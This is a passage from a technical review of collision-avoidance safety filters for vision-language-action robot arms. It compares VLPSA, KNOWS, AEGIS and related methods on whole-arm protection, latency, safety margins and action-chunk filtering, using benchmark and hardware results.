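The theorem assumes that the samples stay outside the enlarged obstacles, which requires the QP to have a solution. Wilkinson and colleagues argue in the April paper that using one function for the whole scene prevents conflicts between constraints, but the QP had no solution in some of their runs when ε was 20 cm or more. They also note that no command can protect the arm's base from an approaching obstacle, because the base cannot move. As with AEGIS, the low-level controller must also follow the commanded velocities accurately.

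### Combining a coarse and a fine grid

A computer solves Poisson's equation on a grid, and a 1 cm grid over the whole workspace takes too long to solve when obstacles are moving. VLPSA therefore uses 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells for a cube 50 cm wide around the task. This gives two functions, h_c for the coarse grid and h_f for the fine one, and the filter takes the larger value at each point:

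h = max(h_c, h_f)

Taking the larger value is safe because a coarse cell counts as occupied if any fine cell inside it does. The coarse grid may therefore mark a narrow open gap as closed, but it doesn't mark a gap as open when the fine grid shows it as closed. If either function is positive, the point is free. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the maximum as a logical OR and the minimum as an AND.

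Using only the fine grid inside the cube would make the filter treat the cube's faces as walls, because the solver sets h_f to zero there, even in empty space. Taking the maximum of h_f and h_c avoids this because h_c is larger near the faces.

The maximum has a kink where the two functions cross, so VLPSA doesn't differentiate it. Instead, it gives each sample point one constraint per grid and loosens the constraint for the lower function by the difference between the two values. At a face of the cube, for instance, h_f is zero and the ordinary condition would forbid any further movement outwards. The loosened condition lets h_f fall at a rate of up to 2αh_c, so the arm can pass through. The loosening shrinks to zero as the two values approach each other, which keeps the filter's output from jumping.

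### Adding the held object

When the robot grasps something, VLPSA adds sample points on the surface of a volume that encloses the object. The points move with the gripper:

o_i(q) = p(q) + R(q)·o_i

where o_i is the point's fixed position relative to the gripper, and p and R are the gripper's position and rotation. Each new point adds the same kind of constraint as a point on the arm. If the new points are at least as closely spaced as those on the arm, the theorem covers the object as well.

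The guarantee requires a rigid grasp and a known bounding volume that contains the object throughout. The volume must also be clear of obstacles at the moment of the grasp. In practice it isn't, because an object about to be picked up is resting on something, so the volume's lower sample points start where h is negative. The barrier condition then requires h to rise. With α = 10, a point 1 cm inside the forbidden region must move out at 0.1 m/s or more, and the violation shrinks by at least 63% every tenth of a second. The filter therefore moves the object towards the safe region after pick-up, but the guarantee begins only once the object is clear.

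On the real robot, VLPSA starts with a box from an object detector and enlarges it by d, the farthest any part of the object might shift in the grip. It then removes the parts of the enlarged box where the sensors show that all the space within d is empty. If the object slips farther than d, the guarantee no longer holds.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested the value of the extra points by running VLPSA on SafeLIBERO with and without them. Each suite had 400 episodes.

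| Suite | Collision avoidance, with points | Collision avoidance, without | Safe success, with points | Safe success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 89.8% | 75.8% | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Goal | 86.8% | 82.2% | 53.2% | 44.5% |
| Object | 94.2% | 79.8% | 38.2% | 25.2% |
| Long | 94.0% | 69.0% | 50.2% | 27.8% |
| All | 91.2% | 76.7% | 52.1% | 38.0% |

The points eliminated about 60% of the remaining collisions. Task success hardly changed (55.5% with them, 52.2% without), so most of the gain in safe success came from completing about the same number of tasks with fewer collisions. Without the points, VLPSA still guarded the entire arm but avoided collisions only slightly more often than AEGIS (73.0%) in the same evaluation. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that SafeLIBERO mostly tests collisions near the gripper.

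The simulator provided the obstacles' identities and noiseless depth images, so these figures provide little information about errors in perception. Even so, 8.8% of episodes included a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions to obstacles that never appeared in the camera images, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's invisible collision shapes, which can extend beyond the visible objects and make the arm deviate from its commanded velocity.

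Zhen and colleagues ran a similar ablation with a different filter, WBAG, and found that guarding the arm made a larger difference. WBAG fits a smooth distance function to each link and to the held object. Because an object often settles after the fingers close, WBAG remeasures its position for a short time before treating the grasp as rigid. They counted an episode as unsafe if any object unrelated to the task moved by more than 1 cm. The full filter kept 97.38% of episodes safe, compared with 77.50% when it did not guard the held object and 68.40% when it guarded only the gripper and the held object.

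The last figure may overstate the arm's importance. A filter that put a loose ellipsoid around the gripper alone, and others around the objects in the scene, scored 82.75% in the same test. Some of the collisions at 68.40% may result from WBAG's tighter shapes, which leave less room for error. But in both studies, leaving the held object out of a whole-arm filter led to many collisions. Zhen and colleagues also say that their guarantee does not cover the moment of grasping.

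### Removing the robot from its own map

The sensors that detect obstacles also detect the arm. If they add its surface to the map as occupied space, the sample points on that surface appear to be touching an obstacle. The filter then either steers the arm away from its own mapped surface, which Wilkinson and colleagues call self-evasion, or finds no solution. Moving the arm doesn't help if the sensors keep adding it to the map at its new position.

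The usual remedy is to compute the arm's position from its joint angles and delete the sensor points there. *Multi 3D Camera Mapping for Predictive and Reflexive Robot Manipulator Trajectory Estimation* (2016) did this with cylinders 5 mm larger than the links. But a small calibration error shifts the deleted region relative to the image. *FlowBotHD* (2024) used a standard software package to remove the arm, and such errors occasionally left some of the robot's points in the scene.

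VLPSA builds its mask from the sample points it already has. It discards any sensor reading that falls within a set radius plus 2 cm of a sample point. The extra 2 cm allows for calibration drift, depth noise and the arm's motion during a laser sweep. Depth cameras also produce stray points along the line of sight at the edges of objects, so VLPSA stretches each camera's mask along its line of sight. Another sensor with a different view can still detect an obstacle in the stretched region. VLPSA uses the held object's sample points to mask it in the same way, because otherwise the robot would try to move away from the object it was carrying.

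A generous mask is also risky because it deletes real obstacles that come too close. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the mask loses no information as long as no obstacle starts inside it and the robot keeps its distance. A person's hand that moves in faster than the arm can retreat could break the second condition, and the hand might then disappear from the filter's map just before contact.

### Trials on a real arm

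For the hardware trials, Wilkinson and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of a Franka arm putting a banana in a bowl, with no obstacles on the table. When they added clutter, the unfiltered policy completed the task but hit several objects. With VLPSA, the arm completed it without a collision. In a longer trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The robot moved the banana to the bowl twice, resuming the task whenever the space cleared.

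These are demonstrations, and Wilkinson and colleagues report no success or collision rates. They report that h stayed positive at the sample points throughout, but h is computed from the filter's own map, so it would not reflect an obstacle missing from that map. The trials still go further than the April experiments, in which a Franka arm avoided a second robot whose position came from its joint sensors instead of cameras.

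Agarwal reports results for a small SO-101 arm with the filter covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. With the filter, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes and completed the task in 11. Without it, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes and completed the task in 13.

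## Delay: how fast the filter runs and how old its information is

A filter can correct an action within a millisecond and still let the arm hit something, because the obstacle has moved since the sensors last measured it. Three kinds of delay matter. Solving for the safe action takes time. Updating the obstacle map also takes time, so its positions are always somewhat old. The system must also work out which object the robot should touch and which ones are obstacles, and some filters do this only once, at the start of an episode.

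### Solving for the safe action

The filter's running time is rarely the bottleneck. Hu and colleagues measured 0.356 ms per step for AEGIS's QP on a computer with an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. That is 1.86% of the control cycle and about 1/47 of the time the VLA takes.

AEGIS has a single constraint, but more constraints add little delay. VLPSA's two-grid version has 1,358 constraints, two for each of its 679 sample points, and Wilkinson and colleagues report that its QP took 1.35 ms on the same model of card. Agarwal's filter, with five ellipsoids, took at most 2.2 ms on 99% of steps on a laptop-class processor.

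The slowest of these QPs takes 11.4 ms and belongs to KNOWS, the filter presented in *Your Model Already Knows* (June 2026). KNOWS adds three variables per obstacle for the direction of the separating plane, but the QP is still tiny, with only a handful of constraints, so the time probably comes more from the software around the solver than from solving the QP itself. Filters that use a neural network in place of a geometric formula are slower. The fastest version in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes about 43 ms per step.

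### Updating the map

VLPSA has to solve Poisson's equation again whenever the map changes, and this takes much longer than the QP if the grid is fine. Wilkinson and colleagues timed it for a workspace 2.4 m wide:

| Grid | Poisson solve | QP | Total, with all other processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm cells | 3.4 ms | 0.7 ms | 6.5 ms |
| 2 cm cells | 9.1 ms | 0.8 ms | 23.1 ms |
| 1 cm cells | 91.8 ms | 0.6 ms | 261.6 ms |
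| 3 cm cells, plus 1 cm cells around the task | 4.8 ms | 1.4 ms | 8.5 ms |

Making the cells a third as wide increases both the number of cells and the solve time by a factor of 27. With 1 cm cells throughout, the filter would get fewer than four new maps a second. The two-grid version takes only 2 ms longer in total than the coarse grid alone.

Even 8.5 ms is too long for a filter that runs at 150 Hz, which leaves 6.7 ms per step. To avoid this delay, VLPSA runs the filter separately from the map and Poisson solutions, which update at 40 Hz. The filter uses the latest solutions, so it uses each one for three or four steps. It gets new joint angles at every step, but new obstacle positions only when the map updates. Running the filter faster therefore improves its response to the arm's own motion and reduces the discretisation error that limits α in AEGIS, but it doesn't make the obstacle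 data newer.

The data can also be older than the 25 ms between map updates. VLPSA's laser scanners deliver at most 20 sweeps a second, so a reading can be 50 ms old before a newer one replaces it. Waiting for the next map can add 25 ms, solving adds about 8 ms, and the arm then follows each command for almost 7 ms. If only the scanners can see an obstacle, the arm may therefore be acting on a position that is about 90 ms old, not counting the time to send the data.

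### How much margin an old map needs

Suppose an obstacle is moving towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s and the map is 100 ms old. Since the sensors measured it, the obstacle has moved

0.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 5 cm

so the filter has to treat it as 5 cm closer than the map shows. In general the extra margin is v·τ, where v is the obstacle's speed and τ is the age of the map.

Without the margin, if the map shows a gap of 6 cm when the real gap is 1 cm, a filter designed for static obstacles with α = 10 allows the gripper to approach at 0.6 m/s. The correct limit for a 1 cm gap is a total closing speed of 0.1 m/s. The obstacle is already closing at 0.5 m/s, so the gripper should be retreating at 0.4 m/s.

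The 5 cm margin corrects the position but not the speed. A filter that also includes the obstacle's velocity in its constraint, as VLPSA's does through the term ∂h/∂t, would now order the retreat. A filter without this term would still allow an approach at 0.1 m/s. It would start to push the gripper back only when the computed gap became negative, and the gripper would match the obstacle's speed only at a computed gap of −5 cm, where 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 m/s. Such a filter needs a second margin of v/α, for a total of

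v·(τ + 1/α) = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10 cm

Neither KNOWS nor Agarwal's filter includes the obstacle's velocity, so both need the larger margin.

Adding a 5 cm margin around every object narrows the space between two neighbours by 10 cm, which may leave no room for the gripper on a crowded table. Margins also work only if the arm can get out of the way fast enough.

### Reading the target from the policy's attention

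An obstacle map does not show which objects the robot may touch. AEGIS uses its vision-language model to identify the obstacle only once, because running the model at every step would be too slow. If the obstacle then moves, the filter keeps the robot away from the obstacle's old position. VLPSA's map stays current, but the task description determines which objects the filter removes from it.

KNOWS gets the target from the VLA itself. π0.5 is a transformer, a network that splits its input into small units called tokens. Some tokens represent patches of the camera image, and others represent the actions being generated. In each layer, several attention heads calculate how much each token draws on each of the others. *Your Model Already Knows* reports that in a few of these heads, the action tokens draw mainly on the patches that show the object the robot is about to approach.

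The researchers chose the attention head by running π0.5 on four episodes, one for each task in the easier level of the Spatial suite, and measuring how much of each head's attention fell on the correct object. The correct object was the item to pick up during the reach and the destination during placement. Head 3 in layer 12 scored highest, and they used it for all four suites without further training. Reading it takes 0.8 ms per policy call, because KNOWS recalculates the attention weights for this one head from values the network already computed.

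The filter then has to turn attention on patches into a choice of object:

1. At the start of the episode, a segmentation network outlines every movable object, and KNOWS fits an ellipsoid to each. It keeps the shapes fixed from then on and updates only the positions of their centres.
2. KNOWS projects the ellipsoids onto the camera image and gives each object the attention that falls within its outline. It adds this up over a window of recent frames, because a single frame is noisy.
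3. It divides each object's total by the area of its outline. Otherwise, a large or nearby object could win simply by covering more patches.
4. If the highest score is clearly ahead of the second highest, that object becomes the target and the filter ignores it. All the others are obstacles. If the lead is too small, every object is an obstacle, including the one that the robot needs to pick up.

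AEGIS guards against only the one obstacle it selects, while KNOWS guards against everything except its selected target. KNOWS therefore handles clutter better, but if it selects the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object from collisions and keeps the gripper away from the real target.

The target estimate can also be older than the positions. The paper describes it as available at every step, but it uses attention from the policy call, and one call supplies eight actions. At 20 actions a second, the latest attention reading can be 0.4 seconds old. This delay probably matters little, since the target changes only a few times in an episode.

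A bigger concern is that the signal depends on how well the policy is doing. In 80 episodes from the Long suite, the researchers checked whether attention on the target early in the episode predicted success. Given one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had the higher attention density 89% of the time. They suggest using low density as a warning of failure, but the result also means the filter's information about the target tends to be worst when the policy is already struggling. They expect a weaker policy to produce more diffuse attention, and their main results are for π0.5 alone.

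### Does KNOWS fit into 50 milliseconds?

At 20 commands a second, the filter has 50 ms per step. The average times over 200 steps were:

| Work at each step | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding the objects in the image | 19.3 ms |
| Computing their positions from depth data | 9.1 ms |
| Identifying the target | 9.4 ms |
| Solving the QP | 11.4 ms |
| Total | 49.3 ms |

This leaves less than a millisecond to spare on average, and the paper gives no percentiles. If the times vary even slightly, many steps will take longer than 50 ms. The researchers say that a lighter detector or a lower image resolution would easily reduce the total.

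The total also leaves out the policy, which ran on a second graphics card. A policy call takes 243 ms. *Your Model Already Knows* divides this by the eight actions in a chunk, which gives about 30 ms per action, and concludes that the system keeps up with the control rate. With two cards it can, because the eight actions last 400 ms, so the policy has time to finish the next chunk while the arm executes the current one.

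A single card of the same type would be busy for 397 ms of every 400 ms, with 243 ms spent on the policy and 154 ms on eight runs of the segmentation network. This assumes that all other work runs on the main processor and that the two networks don't slow each other down. Even then, the segmentation network might have to wait for a policy call to finish, which could leave the obstacle positions almost five steps out of date.

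The average of 30 ms is also misleading if the robot does not overlap computing and moving. *SR-VLA* (2026), which studies pauses in VLA execution, defines the pause between two chunks as

T_stall = max(0, T_inf − T_hidden)

where T_inf is the time needed to prepare the next chunk and T_hidden is the part of it that passes while the robot is still moving. If the robot finishes one chunk before it requests the next, T_hidden is zero. The arm then stops for 243 ms after every eight actions, and dividing by eight does not make the pause any shorter. Obstacles keep moving during that time.

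### Results with static and moving obstacles

*Your Model Already Knows* tested KNOWS on the two standard levels of SafeLIBERO and on a new one with moving obstacles. The baseline was its imitation of AEGIS, which never updates the obstacle's position after the start. The table gives the safe success rates, each based on 200 episodes:

| Suite | Level I, fixed at start | Level I, KNOWS | Level II, fixed at start | Level II, KNOWS | Moving, fixed at start | Moving, KNOWS |
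|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.0% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 34.0% | 54.5% |
| Object | 73.0% | 70.5% | 80.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 70.5% |
| Goal | 82.0% | 81.0% | 36.5% | 52.0% | 9.5% | 63.5% |
| Long | 36.5% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 24.0% | 18.5% | 34.5% |

With static obstacles, KNOWS does worse than the fixed baseline in six of the eight comparisons, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On average, it collided in 27% of episodes, compared with 21% for the baseline and 82% without any filter. The paper calls the two filters comparable, which is fair for most of the table, especially since the baseline had perfect information about which object was the obstacle.

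The exception is the Long suite at Level II, where KNOWS collided in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14% for the baseline. It also completed fewer tasks than the unfiltered policy (35% compared with 47%). The paper does not explain this. The tasks in this suite have several stages, so the target changes more often, and KNOWS has more chances to choose the wrong object. The larger number of constraints may also interfere with the policy.

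With moving obstacles, KNOWS clearly performed best in every suite. It collided in 27% of episodes, about as often as with static obstacles, while the fixed baseline collided in 71% and the unfiltered policy in 76%. The baseline's filter used old obstacle positions, so it offered hardly any protection. In the Object suite, the baseline's safe success rate was slightly lower than with no filter (40% against 44%).

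This comparison tested only updates at every step and no updates at all, so it doesn't show how often a filter needs to update its information. The researchers chose the obstacles' speed so that the filter would need a new position at every step, but each obstacle moved in a straight line for 30 control steps, or 1.5 seconds, and then stopped. A filter that updated the obstacle's position once, after the obstacle had stopped, might have avoided some of the same collisions.

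The test also leaves out the effect of slow computation. The obstacles move a set distance per control step, so they move no farther when a step takes 80 ms to compute than when it takes 50 ms. Around a real robot, they would move farther during the longer step. The collision rates therefore show the value of current positions, but only the timing measurements address whether KNOWS can supply them in time.

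### Tracking an obstacle on a laptop

Agarwal avoids running a neural network at every update. A detector finds the hazard once, at the start, and the filter then tracks it with optical flow, a classical technique that follows small patches of pixels from one image to the next. The filter moves the hazard's ellipsoid according to the median shift of the patches. If too little of the original image matches, the ellipsoid stays where it is while the tracker searches nearby for the object.

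The method assumes there is only one hazard to follow. The hazard must stay at its original height, because the filter finds its new position by projecting the shifted image point onto a horizontal plane. It also must not rotate much, because the ellipsoid keeps its orientation.

In return, the tracker and the QP are light enough to run on the CPU of a laptop-class chip, which leaves the integrated GPU free for the policy. The filter and the policy therefore don't compete for the GPU, as they would if KNOWS ran on a single card. Agarwal also shortened the π0.5 call from 343 to 177 ms by removing an unused camera input, reducing the space reserved for text, and generating each chunk in five denoising steps instead of ten. Each call supplies ten actions, which last 500 ms, so the next call has ample time to finish while the arm moves.

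The tracker updates a hazard's position every five control steps, or 250 ms. In Agarwal's simulations, the hazards moved at 5 cm/s, so they travelled 1.25 cm between updates. At 0.5 m/s, the speed in the earlier example, they would travel 12.5 cm, and the filter would often be acting on a position the hazard had already left.

Against slow hazards, the filter reduced collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes and raised safe success from 29.35% to 50.43%. These figures cover six conditions, including a stationary hazard, a small circular orbit and movements of up to 30 cm. When the hazard moved 30 cm and stopped, the collision rate was 22.44%, compared with 29.17% for AEGIS. When it moved 5 cm, the rates were 25.32% and 42.47%. Some of this advantage comes from guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, but Agarwal's ablations show that tracking recovers most of the protection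 that a frozen estimate loses.

The average of 27.27% is only slightly above the filter's 25.19% on the static benchmark. The scenes are not identical, but the small difference suggests that most of the remaining collisions have causes other than the hazard's motion, such as poorly fitted ellipsoids and the unguarded elbow.

### Margins that depend on the age of a verdict

Some judgements need a vision-language model, such as whether an object that has just entered the workspace is a box or a person's hand. The model's answers arrive late and can become wrong without warning. Multiplying speed by the age of the information estimates the error in an object's position, so it can't account for a mistake about what the object is.

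*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) addresses this problem on a wheeled robot. A vision-language model uses the camera image to rate how strongly the robot should yield, from 0 to 1. The rating sets α in the barrier condition, so the robot slows down earlier for a person than for a box. With the obstacle in the same place, the robot left 40 cm more room for a person.

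The filter runs every 17 ms, but a rating takes 158 ms on average, so the controller never waits for one. It uses the most recent rating, and after 1.8 seconds without a new one it relies on geometry alone. An outdated rating can make the robot less cautious than it should be around a person, but a separate limit based on distance and speed caps α regardless of the rating.

A fixed cut-off treats a rating that is 1.7 seconds old like a new one. A filter for a small tabletop arm, proposed in August 2026, changes the margin gradually instead. It is also called AEGIS, but it is separate from Hu and colleagues' filter. It keeps an estimate p of the probability that an object in the workspace is a person. A new verdict moves p up or down, and p then drifts back towards a cautious default p₀:

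p(age) = p₀ + (p_new − p₀)·e^(−age/T)

where p_new is the value just after the verdict and T sets how quickly the verdict loses its influence. The margin around the object grows with p.

Suppose the default is 0.5, T is one second, and the filter adds a margin proportional to p, reaching 10 cm when p is 1. A new verdict of "object" lowers p to 0.1, which gives a margin of 1 cm. Without another verdict, the margin grows to 3.5 cm after one second and 4.8 cm after three. If the verdict is "person", the margin starts high and shrinks towards 5 cm.

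On the real arm, the tool had to stay out of a radius of 158 mm after a "person" verdict and 56 mm after a fresh "object" verdict. Two simpler filters served as comparisons. With a filter that always treated the obstacle as a person, the arm never delivered its load while a box stood in the way. With a filter that used the latest verdict, the arm delivered every time, but in one of six runs the tool ended up inside the detected outline of the obstacle. With the age-dependent filter, the tool stayed clear in all three runs.

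That is too few runs to establish a difference, and the one failure followed a brief loss of tracking. The age-dependent filter also had an additional fixed buffer that the others lacked. In a simplified simulation, it was significantly safer than trusting the latest verdict when neither rule had the buffer, but the difference disappeared when both did. A somewhat larger constant margin may therefore achieve much of the same effect.

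The implementation also starts counting a verdict's age when the verdict arrives, although the verdict describes the scene when the camera took the image. The filter therefore underestimates every verdict's age by the model's response time, and the margin after an "object" verdict is too small. The developers calculate that the fixed buffer does not fully cover this error in the worst case. Recording when the image is taken would fix it.

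## Filtering a whole action chunk

AEGIS corrects one action at a time, but the later actions in a chunk work only if the earlier ones have brought the gripper to the right place. A filter that changes three actions can therefore make the next three fail, even if it leaves them unchanged.

### How small corrections add up

Suppose a chunk consists of eight relative displacements. Each moves the gripper 1 cm forward, and actions 3, 4 and 5 also move it 1 cm to the left. After action 8, the fingers close on a block. A milk carton stands directly to the left of the gripper for the first five steps, so the filter removes the leftward part of actions 3, 4 and 5. The other five actions are safe and pass unchanged.

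The table shows how far left the gripper is after each action. The last column is for a policy that outputs absolute positions and an arm that can move at most 1 cm sideways per step.

| After action | Planned | Filtered, relative displacements | Filtered, absolute waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 5 | 3 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 6 | 3 cm | 0 cm | 1 cm |
| 7 | 3 cm | 0 cm | 2 cm |
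| 8 | 3 cm | 0 cm | 3 cm |

With relative displacements, the gripper ends up 3 cm to the right of the block. If the block is 4 cm wide and the fingers open to 8 cm, a centered grasp leaves only 2 cm of clearance on each side, so a finger hits the block.

Absolute waypoints pull the gripper back because each one specifies a position rather than a displacement. The drawback is a sudden catch-up motion. Without the speed limit, the controller would try to cover the 3 cm in one 50 ms step, which is 0.6 m/s.

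The drift from relative displacements lasts until the policy acts on a new image, so a shorter execution horizon limits it but makes the motion jerkier. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid filtering actions independently because the errors compound and the robot's motion drifts from the policy's plan. Park and colleagues similarly point out that staying close to the current action does not ensure that the robot can recover the rest of the path.

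Filtering actions separately can also make the arm shake. With α = 10, a 5 mm error in the measured gap changes the permitted approach speed by 5 cm/s. If the error varies from step to step, the permitted speed does too.

### Optimising all the actions together

The appendix of *LIBERO-Safety* (June 2026) proposes a filter that corrects the whole chunk before the robot executes any of it. For a chunk of H actions, it solves

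min over u, ξ of Σ‖u_k − u_k,nom‖² + λ Σ‖u_k − u_{k−1}‖² + ρ Σ ξ_k

subject to, at every step k of the chunk,

z_{k+1} = f(z_k, u_k)

h(z_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(z_k) − ξ_k,  with ξ_k ≥ 0

The model f predicts the robot's next state z from its current state and action. The function h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a fixed safety margin. The objective's three terms penalise departures from the policy's actions, abrupt changes between consecutive actions, and violations of the barrier condition. The slack variable ξ_k measures the violation at step k.

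A joint filter can start correcting for an obstacle several steps ahead. In the example above, suppose that γ = 1, λ = 0, there is no slack, and the gripper starts exactly at the safety margin. The optimal solution shifts each of the first five actions 0.6 cm to the right. The gripper moves as far as 1.2 cm from the margin and is back at it after action 5. The sum of squared changes is 1.8, compared with 3 for the separate corrections.

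The gripper still misses the block by 3 cm. With relative displacements, the objective penalises changes to the actions but not the position error that remains afterwards. The smoothness term hardly helps, since the miss is still 2.8 cm with λ = 1. If the actions are absolute positions, the first term pulls the gripper back and the smoothness term softens the jump. A designer who has to use relative displacements could get the same effect by penalising distance from the planned positions.

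The smoothness term also changes chunks that were already safe. With λ = 1 and no carton, the filter would spread the three leftward moves over all eight actions, changing the path but keeping the total at 3 cm. If the program included the command that opens and closes the fingers, the term would smooth that command too.

The slack lets the filter return a chunk that violates the barrier. If ρ is large enough, this happens only when no safe chunk exists, but if ρ is too small, it also happens whenever avoiding the violation would change the chunk too much. *LIBERO-Safety* describes the constraint as keeping the robot in the safe set over the whole chunk, but this holds only when every ξ_k is zero.

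A filter that runs once per chunk also can't respond to anything that happens during the chunk, such as a hand reaching into the workspace. The program could include moving obstacles, but only with a forecast of their positions at each step.

The evidence for this filter is a single case study on a real robot. A π0 policy had to put a blue bowl on a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the way. Without the filter, the robot knocked the bottle over. With it, the robot went around the bottle and finished the task. The appendix states that correcting the actions jointly greatly reduces oscillation, but it includes no comparison with a filter that corrects each action separately. It also doesn't report the solving time or the number of trials, so the success rate is unknown.

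*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* also constrains the whole chunk, but during denoising, so the model can adapt the other actions to the correction.

### Tracking the chunk as a trajectory

VLPSA keeps the plan and the safety check separate. It connects the chunk's waypoints with straight lines to form a continuous reference path x_d(t), and a 150 Hz controller steers the gripper along it. If an obstacle pushes the gripper off the path, the controller brings it back once there is room.

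The tracking error e has six components, three for position and three for orientation. VLPSA combines them into one number, V = ½eᵀWe, where the matrix W sets their relative importance. The QP from the section on whole-arm protection then becomes

min over v, δ of ‖v − v_nom‖² + p·δ²

subject to  ḣ_i ≥ −α·h_i at every sample point i,  and  V̇ ≤ −κV + δ,  with δ ≥ 0

where v is the vector of joint velocities. The last constraint makes the tracking error shrink. It includes a slack variable δ, whereas the safety constraints have none. When the path leads through an obstacle, the two requirements conflict, and δ grows until the QP has a solution. The robot then tracks the path only as well as safety allows.

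Suppose κ is 10 and the gripper is 3 cm from a stationary reference point. Once the obstacle is gone, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−10t), so the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−5t). The error is at most about 1.1 cm after 0.2 seconds and 0.4 cm after 0.4 seconds. VLPSA's formula for V̇ leaves out the motion of the reference, so the gripper can lag behind a moving one. If the tracking constraint alone drove the arm, the lag would settle at 4 cm for a reference moving at 0.2 m/s. A larger κ would reduce this lag.

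The reference also keeps moving while an obstacle holds the gripper back. If the robot executed long chunks this way, the gripper might later head straight for a distant point and skip part of the path, such as the descent to an object. VLPSA largely avoids this by requesting a new chunk ten times a second. PACS, the filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), also turns the chunk into a trajectory, but it keeps the robot on the path and changes only the timing of the motion.

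Nobody seems to have compared VLPSA's tracking with correcting each action separately while keeping everything else equal. In Wilkinson and colleagues' evaluation, AEGIS, which corrects actions separately, completed 68.1% of the tasks and VLPSA completed 55.5%. VLPSA guards far more of the robot, which probably explains much of the difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that tracking preserves the task better. Wilkinson and colleagues also describe failures in which the policy's short-term goal was unsafe and the robot needed a longer plan, and tracking doesn't help if the path it returns to leads into the obstacle.

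### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

Both approaches are harder to apply when the policy computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. *SmoothRL* (2026) calls this asynchronous execution the standard paradigm for large general-purpose robot policies.

Let d be the number of control steps that pass during a policy call. During the call, the robot executes d more actions from the old chunk. When the new chunk arrives, its first d actions are out of date, so the robot skips them. Agouzoul lists typical delays for π0 at 50 commands per second: one step on a consumer graphics card, two on a computer aboard the robot, and 13 over a slow cloud connection.

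Switching directly to the new chunk can cause a jolt. Black and colleagues illustrate this with an old chunk that passes above an obstacle and a new one that passes below it. Averaging the two reduces the jolt but produces poor actions. When they added 100 ms of delay on a real robot, averaging made the arms oscillate so much that they triggered the protective stop.

Their solution, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It freezes the d actions that the robot will execute during the call and generates the rest to fit, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished chunk as

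Â = A^τ + (1 − τ)·v(A^τ, o, τ)

and then adds a correction to v that pushes Â towards the remaining actions of the old chunk. A weight for each action sets the strength of the push. With 16 actions, a delay of four steps and an execution horizon of five, the weights are:

- 1 for the first four actions, which the robot is already committed to
- falling from 0.71 to 0.01 over the next seven, which the old chunk also covers but the new one may revise
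- 0 for the last five, which the old chunk does not cover

The middle group matters because a short frozen section alone may not stop the model from switching to another way of doing the task. On six real tasks with two arms, real-time chunking worked as fast with 200 ms of added delay as without it, while a robot that stopped to wait for each chunk slowed steadily as the delay grew. The correction requires backpropagation through the network at every denoising step, which lengthened a π0.5 call from 76 to 97 ms.

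*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removes this overhead by changing the training. The model receives the first d actions of a demonstration without noise and learns to generate the rest, where d varies at random. In real-world tests of box building and espresso making, this variant performed about as well as the original and cut the total delay from 135 to 108 ms. However, it loses the original's gradual weights because it conditions only on the committed actions.

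Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, change the model's input instead. The image is out of date by the time the new chunk starts, but the robot's own position at that moment is predictable. If the call starts in state s₁ and the robot will execute a₁ and a₂ in the meantime, VLASH gives the model

s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂

together with the current image. If the actions are absolute positions, the last committed action is itself the estimate. Tang and colleagues found that VLAs tend to neglect the robot state, so they fine-tune the model on examples that pair one image with several later states and the actions that follow. The method made π0.5 fast enough to return 11 of 20 ping-pong serves. With real-time chunking it returned none.

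### When the filter changes the committed actions

Real-time chunking, its training-time variant and VLASH all assume that the robot will execute the committed actions as the policy issued them. A filter that corrects actions just before execution breaks this assumption. No one appears to have published a test of any of these methods with a safety filter, so the consequences described here are inferred from how the methods work.

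In the earlier example, suppose the policy starts computing the next chunk after action 2 and needs three steps. Actions 3, 4 and 5 are then committed, and VLASH predicts that the gripper will be 3 cm further left when the new chunk begins. But the filter cancels the leftward movement, so if the new chunk consists of relative displacements, all of it runs 3 cm too far to the right. The camera image doesn't show the error because it was taken before the filter intervened. The following chunk is the first that can correct it.

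The same position error arises with real-time chunking, because the new actions are meant to follow the committed ones. Real-time chunking may also prolong stalls. A stall can end when a new chunk happens to lead around the obstacle, but real-time chunking is designed to suppress such changes of plan. If the old chunk was heading for the carton, the new one will tend to head there too, and the filter will have to cancel that motion again.

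The size of the position error depends on the delay. If the filter stops an arm that should be moving at 0.2 m/s, the prediction is wrong by

0.2 m/s × the duration of the policy call

Agouzoul's estimate of 31 ms for a local consumer card gives 0.6 cm, which many grasps would tolerate. The slow cloud connection's 273 ms gives 5.5 cm. The conflict is therefore likely to matter most for large models running far from the robot.

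The closest existing work is REMAC, from *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026). According to *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), REMAC uses masked chunks to correct and continue trajectories in which some actions are missing or perturbed, so it handles differences between planned and executed motion. A filter's corrections are one such difference, but they are larger than ordinary tracking errors and more systematic, since they always point away from the obstacle.

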